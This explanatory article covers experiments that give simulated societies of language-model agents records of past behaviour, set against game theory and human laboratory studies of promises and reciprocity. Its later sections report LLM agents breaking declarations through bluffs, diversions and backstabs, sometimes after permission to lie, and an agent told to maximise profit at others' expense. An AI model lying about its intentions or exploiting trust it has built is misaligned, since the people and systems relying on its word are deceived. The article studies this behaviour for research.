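# Effects of reputation records on cooperation in multi-agent simulations of language models

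## What a reputation record is and what it is meant to change

A reputation record is information about how someone has behaved, which others can consult before dealing with them. Credit files and seller ratings are everyday examples. AI researchers now add such records to small simulated societies of language models and observe whether the members fight less, share better or last longer when they can look up one another's records.

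A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, responds to text with text. It becomes an *agent* when a second program treats its replies as decisions. In a simulation, the second program keeps track of which turn it is, what each agent owns and who is still playing. At the start of each turn, it sends the model a prompt for each agent that describes the state of the game, gives the rules and requests a decision. The model returns something like "catch 12 tons" or "attack agent 4". The program applies the decisions, works out the new state and starts the next turn. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) ran twenty agents this way for up to forty turns, in a game of industry, armament and attack over a shared stock.

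A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent's memory is text that the program saves and pastes back into the prompt. A reputation record is therefore a few extra lines in a prompt. Researchers can include those lines in one run and omit them from another while keeping everything else the same, which they cannot do as cleanly in a human community such as a village.

### The problem behind the record

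A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, and score points as follows, agent 1's points first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

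Whatever agent 2 does, agent 1 scores more by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). The same holds for agent 2, so two self-interested agents get 1 point each when they could have had 3. According to *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a game is a social dilemma when T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S, where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for defecting against a cooperator, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The second condition rules out games in which the pair would do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

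The usual example with more than two agents is a *common-pool resource*, a stock that many can draw on and that each use shrinks, such as a fishing ground. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation of one, called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses how much to catch, the program publishes all five catches, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and does not recover. A run lasts at most twelve months.

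If each of the five agents takes 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, and the group can repeat this catch indefinitely. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons instead. The remaining 40 tons grow to only 80, so the group must limit the next month's catch to 30 tons, or 6 each, for the lake to fill again. As in the payoff table, the greedy agent gains and the group loses. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons instead of 20, the other four catch 16 each, and the group's total falls by 10 tons.

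Most models of 2024 did badly at this. Piatti and colleagues ran each one fifteen times, across the lake and two mathematically equivalent settings (a pasture and a polluted river). Of the thirteen models in their main results, eight never kept the resource going for the full twelve months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of its runs. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake setting, with three runs for each of the original models within its budget, and each passed or failed as it had originally. Among the newer models the study added, DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake going for twelve months in every run, while GPT-4o-mini and a small Qwen2.5 model emptied it in the first month.

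Model size soon stopped being a good predictor. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained for step-by-step reasoning beat general models of similar scale, and *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio, 2026) reports a 14-billion-parameter model that sustains the resource. The problem persists in newer models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them in a harsher variant, where an agent that cannot cover a need of 7 units a round drops out for good. When the lake was well stocked and agents had no power to make laws, 72.5% of runs reached the last round with at least one agent left. GPT-5.4 Mini did so in every run and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Unequal power makes things worse. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested eleven recent models and found that the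 survival rate fell by up to 87.3% when some agents had authority over others.

Some of this overharvesting comes from miscalculation rather than selfishness. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest alone, the models picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Adding a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink lengthened survival by four months on average. Silverio attributes most of this kind of gain to the number in the sentence rather than its moral appeal. A record of who kept their word cannot help an agent that can't work out how many fish a lake can spare. It also cannot help in the first month, when the weaker models emptied the lake, because there is no past behavior to record.

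Other failures look more like ones a record might help with. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a shared norm for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year dropped from 53.3% to 33.3%. Curvo and colleagues print a conversation in which an agent named Luke, running on GPT-4o-mini, has just taken 20 tons. Another agent objects, and Luke offers to take 10 next month if everyone else does the same. Luke's offer is a *declaration*, a statement of what an agent intends to do next. GovSim publishes the catch that follows, so the other agents can compare it with the offer, but its rules include no running log of such offers and what the agents then did.

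### Three kinds of reputation information

Researchers use the word "reputation" for at least three things that may appear in an agent's prompt. A *word-deed record* logs whether another agent's later actions matched its announced intentions. An *action record* lists the other agent's past actions but not its announcements. An *evaluative reputation* is a judgement of the other agent formed by other agents, expressed in words or as a score.

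K is an invented agent in a game where agents may attack each other and must announce their next move one turn ahead. Its neighbours are A, B and C. In the table below, the third column alone is K's action record. The last column shows A's opinion of K after each turn, scored from −1 to 1, the scale that Ren and colleagues use.

| Turn | K announced | K did | Word-deed record | A's judgement of K |
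|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no attack | no attack | kept | "Quiet so far." (0.2) |
| 2 | attack on A | attacked A | kept | "Hostile, but gave warning." (−0.4) |
| 3 | attack on B | no attack | broken | "Threatens more than it fights." (−0.3) |
| 4 | attack on A | attacked B | broken | "I armed for nothing." (−0.5) |
| 5 | no attack | attacked A | broken | "Never believe its promises." (−0.9) |

In the action record, turns 1 and 3 are identical because K did nothing in either. The word-deed record distinguishes them, and B has reason to care about the difference, since it may have spent turn 3 preparing for an attack that never came. But the word-deed record also counts turn 2 as a kept declaration, even though K attacked another agent. An agent that announced an attack every turn and always carried it out would have a perfect word-deed record, because the record measures how predictable an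 agent is, not how much harm it does.

How the program condenses the log also matters a great deal. "K kept its word in 2 of 5 turns" is short, which helps when a prompt has to cover many neighbours, but it mixes promises with threats. K kept one of its two promises of peace and carried out one of its three threats. An agent thinking of disarming needs the first figure, while one deciding whether to give in to a threat needs the second.

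The evaluative reputation depends on who is judging. C, whom K never harmed, might write "keeps to itself, a tolerable neighbour" and give K a 0.3 for the same five turns. In the system of Ren and colleagues, the agents write such verdicts themselves, without a formula, and also revise them on hearsay, so an agent can hold an opinion about someone it has never met. A verdict can be wrong, but it can also include context that a log of matches and mismatches leaves out, such as that K gave warning or that K hit someone weaker.

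All three are meant to change what agents expect of each other, and so how they act. *Credibility* is how strongly others expect an agent's action to match its declaration. If A has seen the table above, A should give little weight to K's next promise of peace. If K knows that A has seen it, K has a reason to keep a promise now so that A will believe the next one. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model reasons this way when shown such a record.

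Two patterns of behaviour may follow. *Direct reciprocity* means treating others according to how they treated you, as when A strikes K because K struck A. *Indirect reciprocity* means treating others according to how they treated third parties, as when C refuses to help K because K struck A. An agent needs only a memory of its own dealings for direct reciprocity. A shared record mainly adds information about dealings the agent had no part in, which indirect reciprocity requires.

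### When a broken declaration counts as a lie

Here, a *lie* is a declaration that the agent's next action contradicts, whatever the motive. Bhandary and colleagues use this definition, comparing what an agent announced in public with what it then did rather than trying to infer deception from the model's written reasoning. They sort every pair of declaration and action into one of five types, and K's five turns give an example of each in order.

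Turn 1 is *honest peace*, because K announced no attack and made none. Turn 2 is an *honest threat*, because K named A and attacked A. Turn 3 is a *bluff*, because K threatened B but attacked no one. Turn 4 is a *diversion*, because K named A and attacked B, so A got a false alarm and B got no warning. Turn 5 is a *backstab*, because K promised peace and attacked. The last three all count as lies, but they do very different damage. A bluff may lead the target to waste some defence, while a backstab can destroy an agent that believed the promise and reduced its defences.

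Anyone with the log can apply a definition based on behaviour, and two people will get the same count. But the definition also covers cases that few would call lying.

An agent may depart from its announced action because it has changed its mind for good reasons. In Bhandary and colleagues' game, an attacker wins only if it has more military units than its target, so an agent that announces an attack and then holds back because the target has rearmed counts as having "bluffed". An agent may also make a mistake, such as misreading a number in a long prompt and attacking agent 12 instead of agent 2, which the log will show as a diversion. Or the action may have become impossible. The order of attacks in that game is random each turn and attacks can eliminate players, so the announced target may be gone before the agent can attack. Luke's offer on the lake is harder to record because it was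 conditional. If the others keep overfishing and Luke does too, he will look like a liar in a log that holds only "announced 10, took 20".

The record can also count a dishonest promise as honest. If an agent promises peace while planning an attack, then loses its army before it can strike, the record lists the promise as honest peace. A lie rate can therefore understate dishonest intent as well as overstate it. It instead measures how often a neighbour who believed the declarations would have guessed wrong, which is most of the information the neighbour needs.

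### Five outcomes under one word

When a study finds that a record "improved cooperation", the phrase can refer to any of five outcomes. The first is trust, here meaning an agent's willingness to rely on another's declaration at some risk to itself, for example by leaving a border undefended. The second is the number of attacks. The third and fourth are *individual survival*, the share of agents still in the game when a run ends, and *collective survival*, which means that a run ends without the loss of the whole population. The fifth is the state of the shared resource at the end of the run. These outcomes do not necessarily improve together.

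Suppose ten agents share a stock of 1,200 units, and each agent still in the game uses 10 units a turn. The game should last 20 turns, but if the stock runs out sooner, everybody loses. In a peaceful run, all ten promise peace, believe each other and keep their promises. They use 100 units a turn, so the stock runs out after turn 12. In a violent run, promises mean little, and nine attacks have eliminated six agents by the end of turn 5. If all six kept consuming until then, the group uses 500 units in the first five turns. The four remaining agents use 600 over the next fifteen, and the game reaches turn 20 with 100 units left.

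| | Quiet run | Violent run |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | high | low |
| Attacks | 0 | 9 |
| Individual survival | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Collective survival | no | yes |
| Stock at the end | 0 | 100 |

The quiet society cooperated better by the measures in the first three rows but failed completely by those in the last two. Because it was peaceful, ten consumers stayed alive, and the stock could support only six of them for 20 turns. A researcher who reported only one row could conclude either that the society cooperated better or that it failed, depending on the row.

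Real runs differ in the same way. In Rehm's fishery, with plenty of fish and no lawmaking, all five runs with Mistral Large 3 lasted the full twelve rounds, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents remained at the end. The group never took more in a round than a full lake could replace; agents dropped out because they caught too little to live on. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the stock collapsed after 2.6 rounds on average, while all five agents were still in the game. Five runs per model is a small sample, but the difference between the two models is large.

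Piatti and colleagues say that no single number can describe a game of this kind, and they report six, including how evenly the agents shared the catch and how often someone took too much. But the same label can mean different things in different studies. In GovSim, "survival rate" is the share of *runs* that last twelve months, while Bhandary and colleagues use the term for the share of *agents* left at the end. A survival rate of 40% in the first sense means that six runs in ten collapsed, but in the second sense it is possible even if no run collapsed.

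## What game theory and experiments with people predict

Economists and biologists worked out when a reputation keeps people honest or helpful long before researchers tested reputation records on language models. Most of their models are simple, and the predictions are specific enough for experiments to prove them wrong. The models of honesty assume that agents weigh gains against losses. People only partly fit this assumption, and language models may not fit it.

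### When a record makes honesty pay

Suppose an agent can gain *g*, once, by lying. While others believe its declarations, their belief is worth *v* to it each turn, because neighbours lower their guard or give way to its threats. After every turn the game continues with probability *d*. If the agent lies, the record shows the lie to everyone and nobody believes that agent again. It then loses v on the next turn if there is one, which has probability d, loses v again on the turn after that with probability d², and so on:

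dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d)

Keeping its word pays when g ≤ dv/(1 − d).

The agent can expect d/(1 − d) further turns. If g = 4, v = 1 and d = 0.8, it can expect four, so the lie gains it 4 and loses it 4, and it has just enough reason to stay honest. If d drops to 0.7, it can expect only 2.33 turns, and the lie leaves it 1.67 ahead.

All this assumes that everyone learns of the lie, which a record makes possible. Without one, perhaps only the agent that heard the lie finds out. In a society of twenty that deals in pairs, where each of the nineteen others supplies an equal share of v, the liar at d = 0.8 then risks 4/19, or about 0.21, instead of 4. The record therefore removes the incentive to tell any lie worth between 0.21 and 4. If half the neighbours never look at the record, the upper limit drops to about 2.

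The argument fails if agents know which turn is last. Suppose every agent knows that the game ends after turn 40. On turn 40 an agent has no future belief to protect, so any gain makes lying worthwhile. With g = 4 and v = 1, lying is already worthwhile on turn 37, when three turns remain. Neighbours who can do the same calculation will stop believing declarations from turn 37 on. An agent on turn 36 then has nothing left to protect, so it lies too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. If the game has no fixed end, patient players can sustain cooperation along with many other patterns of play, a result known as the folk theorem.

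People don't seem to reason all the way back from the end of a game. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, start from the common observation that players build reputations early in a game, which strict analysis of some games with a fixed end rules out. They changed the model by making players slightly unsure of one another's payoffs. If neighbours think there is even a small chance that an agent never lies, an opportunist gains by acting honestly, at least until the end is near.

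### How a clean record builds belief, and why an opportunist waits

Suppose a neighbour thinks a newcomer is equally likely to be an honest type, which always keeps its declarations, or an opportunist, which keeps them 60% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds of honesty by its probability if the newcomer is honest divided by its probability if the newcomer is an opportunist. A kept declaration therefore multiplies the odds by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. After n kept declarations in a row, the probability that the newcomer is honest is 1/(1 + 0.6ⁿ).

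| Declarations kept so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an honest type | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

In this version, one broken declaration takes the probability to zero, since the honest type never breaks its word. That is too harsh for a simulation, where an honest agent can break its word by accident. If the honest type breaks its word 5% of the time, five kept declarations raise the probability to 0.91, and one broken declaration after that cuts it to 0.55. The agent then needs five more kept declarations to get back above 0.91.

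Because the estimated probability of honesty rises slowly, an opportunist has a reason to wait before attacking. Suppose a neighbour leaves its border undefended once it puts that probability at 0.9 or higher, and an attack gains 1 against a defended neighbour and 10 against an undefended one. According to the table, the neighbour disarms after the fifth kept declaration. An opportunist that attacks at once gains 1. One that keeps its word five times first gains 10 if the game is still running. At d = 0.8, the probability of that is 0.33, so waiting gains 3.3 on average.

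*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. An agent becomes credible by repeatedly being accurate or useful. The theory explains why long relationships can work without binding contracts and when an agent benefits from exploiting the reputation it has built.

An opportunist that has learned to wait keeps its word every time, rather than 60% of the time, until the turn when it gains most by breaking it. Five kept declarations therefore can't distinguish it from the honest type. A clean record is informative only to the extent that some opportunists are too impatient or careless to keep one. It can also make the rare betrayal more damaging, because neighbours who trust the record lower defences they would otherwise have kept up.

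### Bluffs between states, and threats that come true

International relations scholars have long puzzled over why governments listen to each other's diplomatic statements at all, when a statement costs nothing to make. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, answers with reputations for honesty. She models diplomacy as *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are free and bind nobody, in an endlessly repeated game where similar states find themselves in different situations over time. A state caught bluffing has more trouble communicating in the near future and is less likely to get what it wants. (Sartori's own note in MIT's *Research & Publications* warns of typos in the article's mathematics and refers readers to the appendix of her book.)

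The honesty condition is harder to meet if the loss of credibility is temporary. If neighbours ignore a liar for only three turns, then at d = 0.8 and v = 1 the liar loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95, instead of 4. A lie that gains 4 is then clearly worth telling. When neighbours forgive, or a record displays only the last few turns, keeping people honest requires a smaller temptation or a longer horizon. Situations also differ in importance, so a state that bluffs over a minor island may not be believed a year later when it sincerely threatens war over its capital.

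In diplomacy, if a threatened government gives in, nobody learns whether the threat was real. But a simulation that compares each announced attack with the next move records every bluff as a broken declaration, even if the bluff worked. Such a record should therefore discourage bluffing more strongly than diplomacy does.

Discouraging bluffs does not necessarily lead to peace, since an agent that carries out every threat also has a perfect word-deed record. Suppose an agent has announced an attack and then finds that its payoff from attacking will be 3 lower than from standing down. Without a record, it stands down. With a record, at d = 0.8 and v = 1, it would lose 4 from no longer being believed if it stood down, so it carries out an attack that would otherwise have been a bluff. At d = 0.7 it would lose only 2.33 and would stand down. Patience therefore makes both promises of peace and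 threats more reliable.

Reliable threats might still reduce fighting overall if targets give in or arm themselves in time. The honesty condition doesn't show which effect is larger, because v measures only how much the speaker gains from being believed, and an extortionist whose neighbours pay gains as much from that as a trader does.

### Helping those who help others

Neighbours can use the record to protect themselves. Under indirect reciprocity, they also use it to decide who deserves help, even among agents they have never met.

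The standard model is a *donor game*. Two members of a large population meet, and one of them, the donor, can give up an amount c so that the other gains a larger amount b. They may never meet again. According to the magazine MaxPlanckResearch (2008), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund used a computer simulation in the late 1990s to show that cooperation can evolve among egoists in this game if every participant carries an *image score* that shows others how well it has cooperated. Helping raises the score and refusing lowers it. Donors sustain cooperation by helping only recipients whose score is high enough.

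Whether reputation can sustain cooperation depends on how often donors know it. Suppose everyone helps except when they know that the recipient refuses to help others, and donors know a recipient's reputation with probability q. A member who follows this rule loses c when donating and gains b when receiving, for a net gain of b − c. A member who never helps loses nothing but receives b only from donors who don't know its reputation, for an expected gain of (1 − q)b. Following the rule is better when b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b. If c is 1 and b is 3, donors must know the recipient's reputation more than a third of the time. In a large group without a shared record, q is close to zero because most encounters are between strangers, but a record that everyone can look up brings it close to 1.

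Cooperation also depends on the game lasting long enough. Sigmund (2012) compares players who never help with players who refuse only those who refused someone in their previous round. The conditional helpers can persist against the others as long as c/b is smaller than w, the probability of another round. This is the honesty condition, g ≤ dv/(1 − d), in another form. A helper who refuses saves c once and forfeits b − c in each later round, so g = c, v = b − c and d = w, and the condition reduces to c/b ≤ w. The contest is also *bi-stable*, meaning that whichever kind of player is common enough at the start wins. A record can therefore protect existing cooperation without being able to create it among defectors.

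A weakness of image scoring is that it penalizes donors who punish defectors. Suppose B refuses to help A because A is a known defector. B's score drops, and others may then refuse B. Any donor who does so lowers its own score as well. The review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (2016) contrasts image scoring with *standing*, a rule the economist Robert Sugden had proposed. Under this rule, everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone who is in good standing.

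| What B does | Image scoring | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Helps A | B's score rises | B stays in good standing |
| Refuses A, who is in good standing | B's score falls | B loses good standing |
| Refuses A, who has lost good standing | B's score falls | B stays in good standing |

The difference between image scoring and standing grows once agents make mistakes. Suppose A intends to help but fails. Under image scoring, C sees A's low score and refuses to help A, D sees that refusal and refuses to help C, and the refusals can spread through a population of well-meaning agents. Under standing, C's refusal is justified, so the refusals stop with A. Panchanathan and Boyd, in *A tale of two defectors* (2003), found that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity when the model includes errors, while standing remains stable.

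Standing, however, needs a fuller record than image scoring. To judge B's refusal, a reader must know whom B refused and what that agent's reputation was at the time. A log that lists only "B: helped, helped, refused" supports only image scoring. So does a figure like "kept its word in 80% of turns", because it counts a broken promise to an agent known for betraying others the same as one to a loyal agent. Even a detailed log works only if agents share one view of who is in good standing, and private or mistaken assessments can prevent that.

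### A laboratory test of promises with and without a record

*Words, Deeds, and Lies* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2006) tested the closest human counterpart to a word-deed record. The study held twelve sessions in a computer laboratory with groups of twenty people, mostly University of Pittsburgh undergraduates. Each person played ten rounds of three two-player games, with a new partner every round. One player in each pair, the *sender*, first declared an intended action. The *receiver* saw this declaration and the sender's action against a different partner in the previous round. In half the sessions, receivers also saw the sender's declaration from that previous round, so they could tell whether the sender had lied. Points determined players' chances of winning a dollar, and people took home about $25.

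The three games were the prisoner's dilemma, the *stag hunt* and *chicken*. In the stag hunt, the best reply is to match the partner's move, and both players do best if both cooperate, so a player who means to cooperate has good reason to say so. In chicken, the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move, so a player can benefit from announcing defection just to make the partner back down.

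Showing the old declaration made senders more truthful in the two games that reward lying. It raised the share of declarations that matched actions from 56.3% to 63.7% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 72.6% to 81.1% in chicken. In the stag hunt, the share barely changed (89.3% to 89.6%).

In the prisoner's dilemma, senders kept 44.9% of their promises to cooperate when nobody could check the previous promise, and 55.2% when receivers could. Although promises were more reliable with the check, receivers trusted them no more. They cooperated in response to 38.0% of these promises in sessions without the check and 37.2% in sessions with it.

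The table breaks down the results by the sender's previous round. It covers only prisoner's dilemma rounds in which receivers could check for a lie and the sender was now promising to cooperate.

| Sender's previous round | Receiver cooperated | Sender kept the new promise |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to cooperate and did | 43.0% (77 of 179) | 84.9% (152 of 179) |
| Announced defection and defected | 43.4% (23 of 53) | 26.4% (14 of 53) |
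| Promised to cooperate and defected | 17.2% (16 of 93) | 7.5% (7 of 93) |
| Announced defection but cooperated | 50.0% (7 of 14) | 64.3% (9 of 14) |

Some people had just defected after openly announcing it, and others had just defected after promising to cooperate. Both groups were now promising to cooperate, and a record of actions alone would make them look identical. Receivers who could see the old declaration cooperated with 43.4% of the open defectors and 17.2% of the liars. They were right to expect less from the liars, but these receivers, who were playing for money, confused honesty with cooperation. They cooperated with open defectors just as often as with people who had promised to cooperate and done it, although the open defectors broke about three in four of their new promises.

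Some of these groups are small, and the same people appear in them repeatedly, so Duffy and Feltovich also ran regressions that held the current declaration and the previous action constant. The previous declaration still helped to predict what senders would do in all three games, but they could not show that it helped to predict what receivers would do. They suggest that senders behaved better because they knew receivers could catch a lie, which left receivers with less reason to check.

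The ten-round limit was public, so strict theory predicts no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated anyway, but less at the end. Senders who had kept a promise to cooperate and were making another one cooperated about 85% of the time overall and 70.0% in round ten. The regressions found a last-round drop in truthful play only in the sessions where senders could build a reputation for truthfulness, which fits Sobel's idea that players exploit a good reputation near the end. The drop is much smaller than the complete collapse that reasoning backward from turn 40 to turn 1 implies.

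The record did little for cooperation overall. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (2000), the pair's earlier experiment with the same games, gave players one kind of information or none. In its prisoner's dilemma, players cooperated 22.2% of the time with no information, 40.0% with declarations alone and 40.4% with the previous action alone. Cooperation was no higher with more information in the later experiment, at 35.4% when receivers had both and 39.1% when they also had the old declaration. With six sessions per condition, the difference between these two rates is well within chance.

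Duffy and Feltovich trace this to conflicting evidence. When a player's declaration matched their earlier behaviour, people in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt did about as well as with a single clear signal. When a sender with a history of defecting promised to cooperate, they did about as badly as with no information. Duffy and Feltovich also cite a public-goods experiment by Wilson and Sell (1997), in which the same group repeatedly chose contributions. Contributions were lower when players saw only messages or only past contributions than when they saw neither, and showing both only brought contributions back to the level with neither. The two studies are hard to compare because the baseline in Wilson and Sell's experiment gave players no feedback, but neither supports the assumption that more information about others always helps.

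### How people judge third parties

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, used a donor game to test whether people excuse a justified refusal, as standing requires. Each group included a player whom the experimenters had secretly told never to help. Sooner or later, other players would refuse to help this person. Image scoring predicts that those who refused would then receive less help themselves, while standing predicts that they would not. The players' choices fitted image scoring better, so people largely followed the rule that theorists consider inferior.

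To use standing, a player has to remember a lot, including who refused whom and what the refused person had done before. A program can put all of that in a prompt, so language-model agents might use standing where people did not, provided the record includes the recipients.

Other experiments test whether people pass kindness on to others when no one's reputation is at stake. Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues (2001), in *Direct versus Indirect Reciprocity*, adapted a game in which one player gives money to another, the experimenter multiplies the gift, and the recipient decides how much to give back. In their indirect version, the recipient rewarded someone other than the giver. They also varied whether recipients knew the multiplier for certain. *Measuring Indirect Reciprocity* describes the results of this and similar studies as generally inconclusive. Herne, Lappalainen and Kestilä-Kekkonen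 (2013), in *Experimental comparison of direct, general, and indirect reciprocity*, found that people passed kindness on to a stranger as strongly as they returned it to the person who had been kind to them.

People can pass on kindness without any record, since they only need to know how they were treated themselves. Most evidence that people reward those who were good to *others* comes from repeated games. *Measuring Indirect Reciprocity* points out that in these games, helping someone with a good record also improves the donor's own record, so the help may express approval or may be an investment in the donor's reputation. Researchers can separate the two motives by hiding the donor's record while still showing the recipient's.

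People learn about each other's reputations mostly through talk. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007) studied this in *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*. Fourteen groups of nine students played a donor game in which they sometimes saw a partner's past decisions and sometimes a comment another player had written about that partner. According to an account quoted by Bownds (2007), in *facts are no match for gossip*, donors were more likely to give after reading that a partner was a "generous player" and less likely after reading "nasty miser". Most of the comments were accurate. But gossip also swayed donors who could see the partner's actual decisions, even though it should have given them no new information.

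*Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (2022) found that gossip increases cooperation only when people spread it to help others. This limit is especially relevant to evaluative reputations. People can give a written or spoken judgment more weight than the facts behind it, so its effect depends on why others pass it on.

### Predictions that simulations can test

Researchers can test the following predictions in societies of language models by comparing runs with and without a record.

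1. Lying should fall when agents can see a word-deed record, and it should fall most where a believed lie pays well. In games like the stag hunt, where truth is already the best policy, the record should change very little.
2. Lies should become more common as the expected number of remaining turns shrinks. If the prompt states the last turn, they should cluster near it. Agents that work backwards perfectly would lie from the first turn, which people did not do.
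3. Some agents should keep a clean record for many turns and then backstab a neighbour that has disarmed. Counting lies would understate this. A researcher also has to look at how long the liar's record had been clean and how much the victim lost.
4. Bluffs should become rarer, and agents should carry out a larger share of the threats they still make. The total number of attacks could go either way.
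5. Agents that a liar has never harmed should change how they treat it. If only the victims respond, that is direct reciprocity.
6. If agents follow image scoring, breaking a promise to a known backstabber will damage an agent's reputation as much as any other broken promise. Under standing it won't. The second pattern can appear only if the record says who the other party was.
7. Declarers may become more truthful without listeners becoming more trusting, as in Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma. A study that measures only lies, or only trust, would miss this.

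There is no comparable prediction for collective survival. The honesty condition depends on the gain from a lie, the value of being believed and the length of the game, but not on the size of a shared stock or the number of agents drawing on it. A record could therefore make every agent in a fishing village honest about how much it plans to catch without preventing overfishing.

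## A controlled experiment with and without a record of kept declarations

In June 2026, Bhandary and colleagues had language models play a game with and without a record of whether players did what they said, much as Duffy and Feltovich had done with students. But in the language models' game, twenty agents could rob and eliminate one another, and all of them would lose if they used up a shared stock.

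The paper is a preprint, posted online without peer review. Nine researchers wrote it at Complexity72h, a five-day workshop in London that ended on 26 June, and dated it 30 June. Teams at the workshop work for 72 hours to prepare a paper. This one was written in haste, and a few of its numbers contradict one another. According to Complexity Digest's *72 Hours, 7 Teams, Infinite Complexity* (2026), all 33 projects from earlier years became preprints, and 9 of them were later published after peer review.

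### The rules of the game

Bertolotti and Roman (2024) originally designed the game for simple programmed agents in *Balancing long-term and short-term strategies in a sustainability game*. Each player owns black blocks (polluting industry), green blocks (clean industry) and red blocks (an army). Brown blocks represent the shared biosphere. On each turn, players can use each black or green block either to make new blocks or to convert one kind of industry into the other, but not both. Players may also attack one neighbour.

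Each turn, every black block uses up one brown block, and so does every red block that its owner has no green block to support. A player with 10 green and 12 red blocks therefore uses up only two brown blocks per turn for the red ones. If the brown blocks run out, everybody loses (*extinction*). If one player eliminates all the others, that player wins alone (*domination*). If several players are left after the final turn, they win together (*coexistence*).

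An attack succeeds only if the attacker has more red blocks than the defender. For example, if the attacker has 8 and the defender has 5, both lose 5, and the attacker's remaining 3 can then seize up to 3 industrial blocks, black ones first.

| | Attacker before | Attacker after | Defender before | Defender after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Black | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Green | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

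A player drops out when it has no industry left, so the defender is still in the game. But it has no army, so any neighbour with a single red block can now rob it. Eliminating it in one attack would have taken 20 red blocks, 5 to cancel out its army and 15 to seize its industry. The attack also didn't help the biosphere, because the two players still own a total of 10 black blocks, which use up 10 brown blocks a turn whoever owns them.

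Bhandary and colleagues started each of the twenty agents with 5 black, 5 red and 10 green blocks. The green blocks cover all the red ones, so at first only the 100 black blocks drain the biosphere, at 100 brown blocks a turn. The table shows what would happen over the 40 turns if no agent built or attacked anything.

| Brown blocks at the start | Outcome for an idle society |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | extinct after 10 turns |
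| 2,000 | extinct after 20 turns |
| 4,000 | extinct on turn 40 |
| 6,000 | 2,000 left (33%) |
| 8,000 | 4,000 left (50%) |
| 10,000 | 6,000 left (60%) |

With the three smaller stocks, agents can't survive by doing nothing. They have to get rid of black blocks, and building new ones leaves them less time.

The agents also had a false idea of how the biosphere works. In *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game* (2025), Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues had language models play a version in which one green block could produce two brown ones. Bhandary and colleagues blocked this action but told the agents that it worked, which they call gaslighting. An agent that tried to restore the biosphere therefore wasted that green block's turn. The agents held this false belief both with and without the record, so it can't explain the difference between the two conditions. But agents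 that think they can repair damage later may be more careless throughout, and a record might have a larger or smaller effect on agents that know the truth.

### The switches

All twenty agents ran on gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The program linked them at random, with about five neighbours each, and they could attack only these neighbours. They made their decisions simultaneously. Bhandary and colleagues could turn four additions to the prompt on or off:

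- *Neighbour information* lists the blocks that each neighbour owns.
- *Declarations* let an agent announce whether it will attack next turn, and whom. Its neighbours see the announcement before they act.
- *Permission to lie* is a passage informing the agent that it may lie in its declarations.
- The *word-deed record*, which the study calls reputation memory, summarises each neighbour's past truthfulness.

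They first tried every combination of the four factors once at each of the six stock sizes, 96 runs in all. Without neighbour information, 39 of 48 runs ended in extinction and an average of 3.5% of the biosphere remained. With it, attacks almost tripled, but an average of 22.6% of the biosphere remained and about twice as many runs ended in coexistence.

The main experiment left neighbour information on and used only the three largest stocks, because the smaller ones usually ran out early. The main results therefore come from fairly rich worlds, where even an idle society would survive. The experiment compared five regimes. One had no declarations, and the other four had declarations, with lying either allowed or not and the record either present or absent.

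### What declarations changed

Extinction fell from 40% of runs without declarations to 7% with them. Coexistence rose from 60% to 88%, and the remaining 5% of runs with declarations ended in domination. But attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run, and individual survival fell from 0.65 to 0.35, or from 13 agents to 7. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that declarations reorganise conflict instead of suppressing it, with many agents eliminated and a core of survivors left on a better-preserved biosphere.

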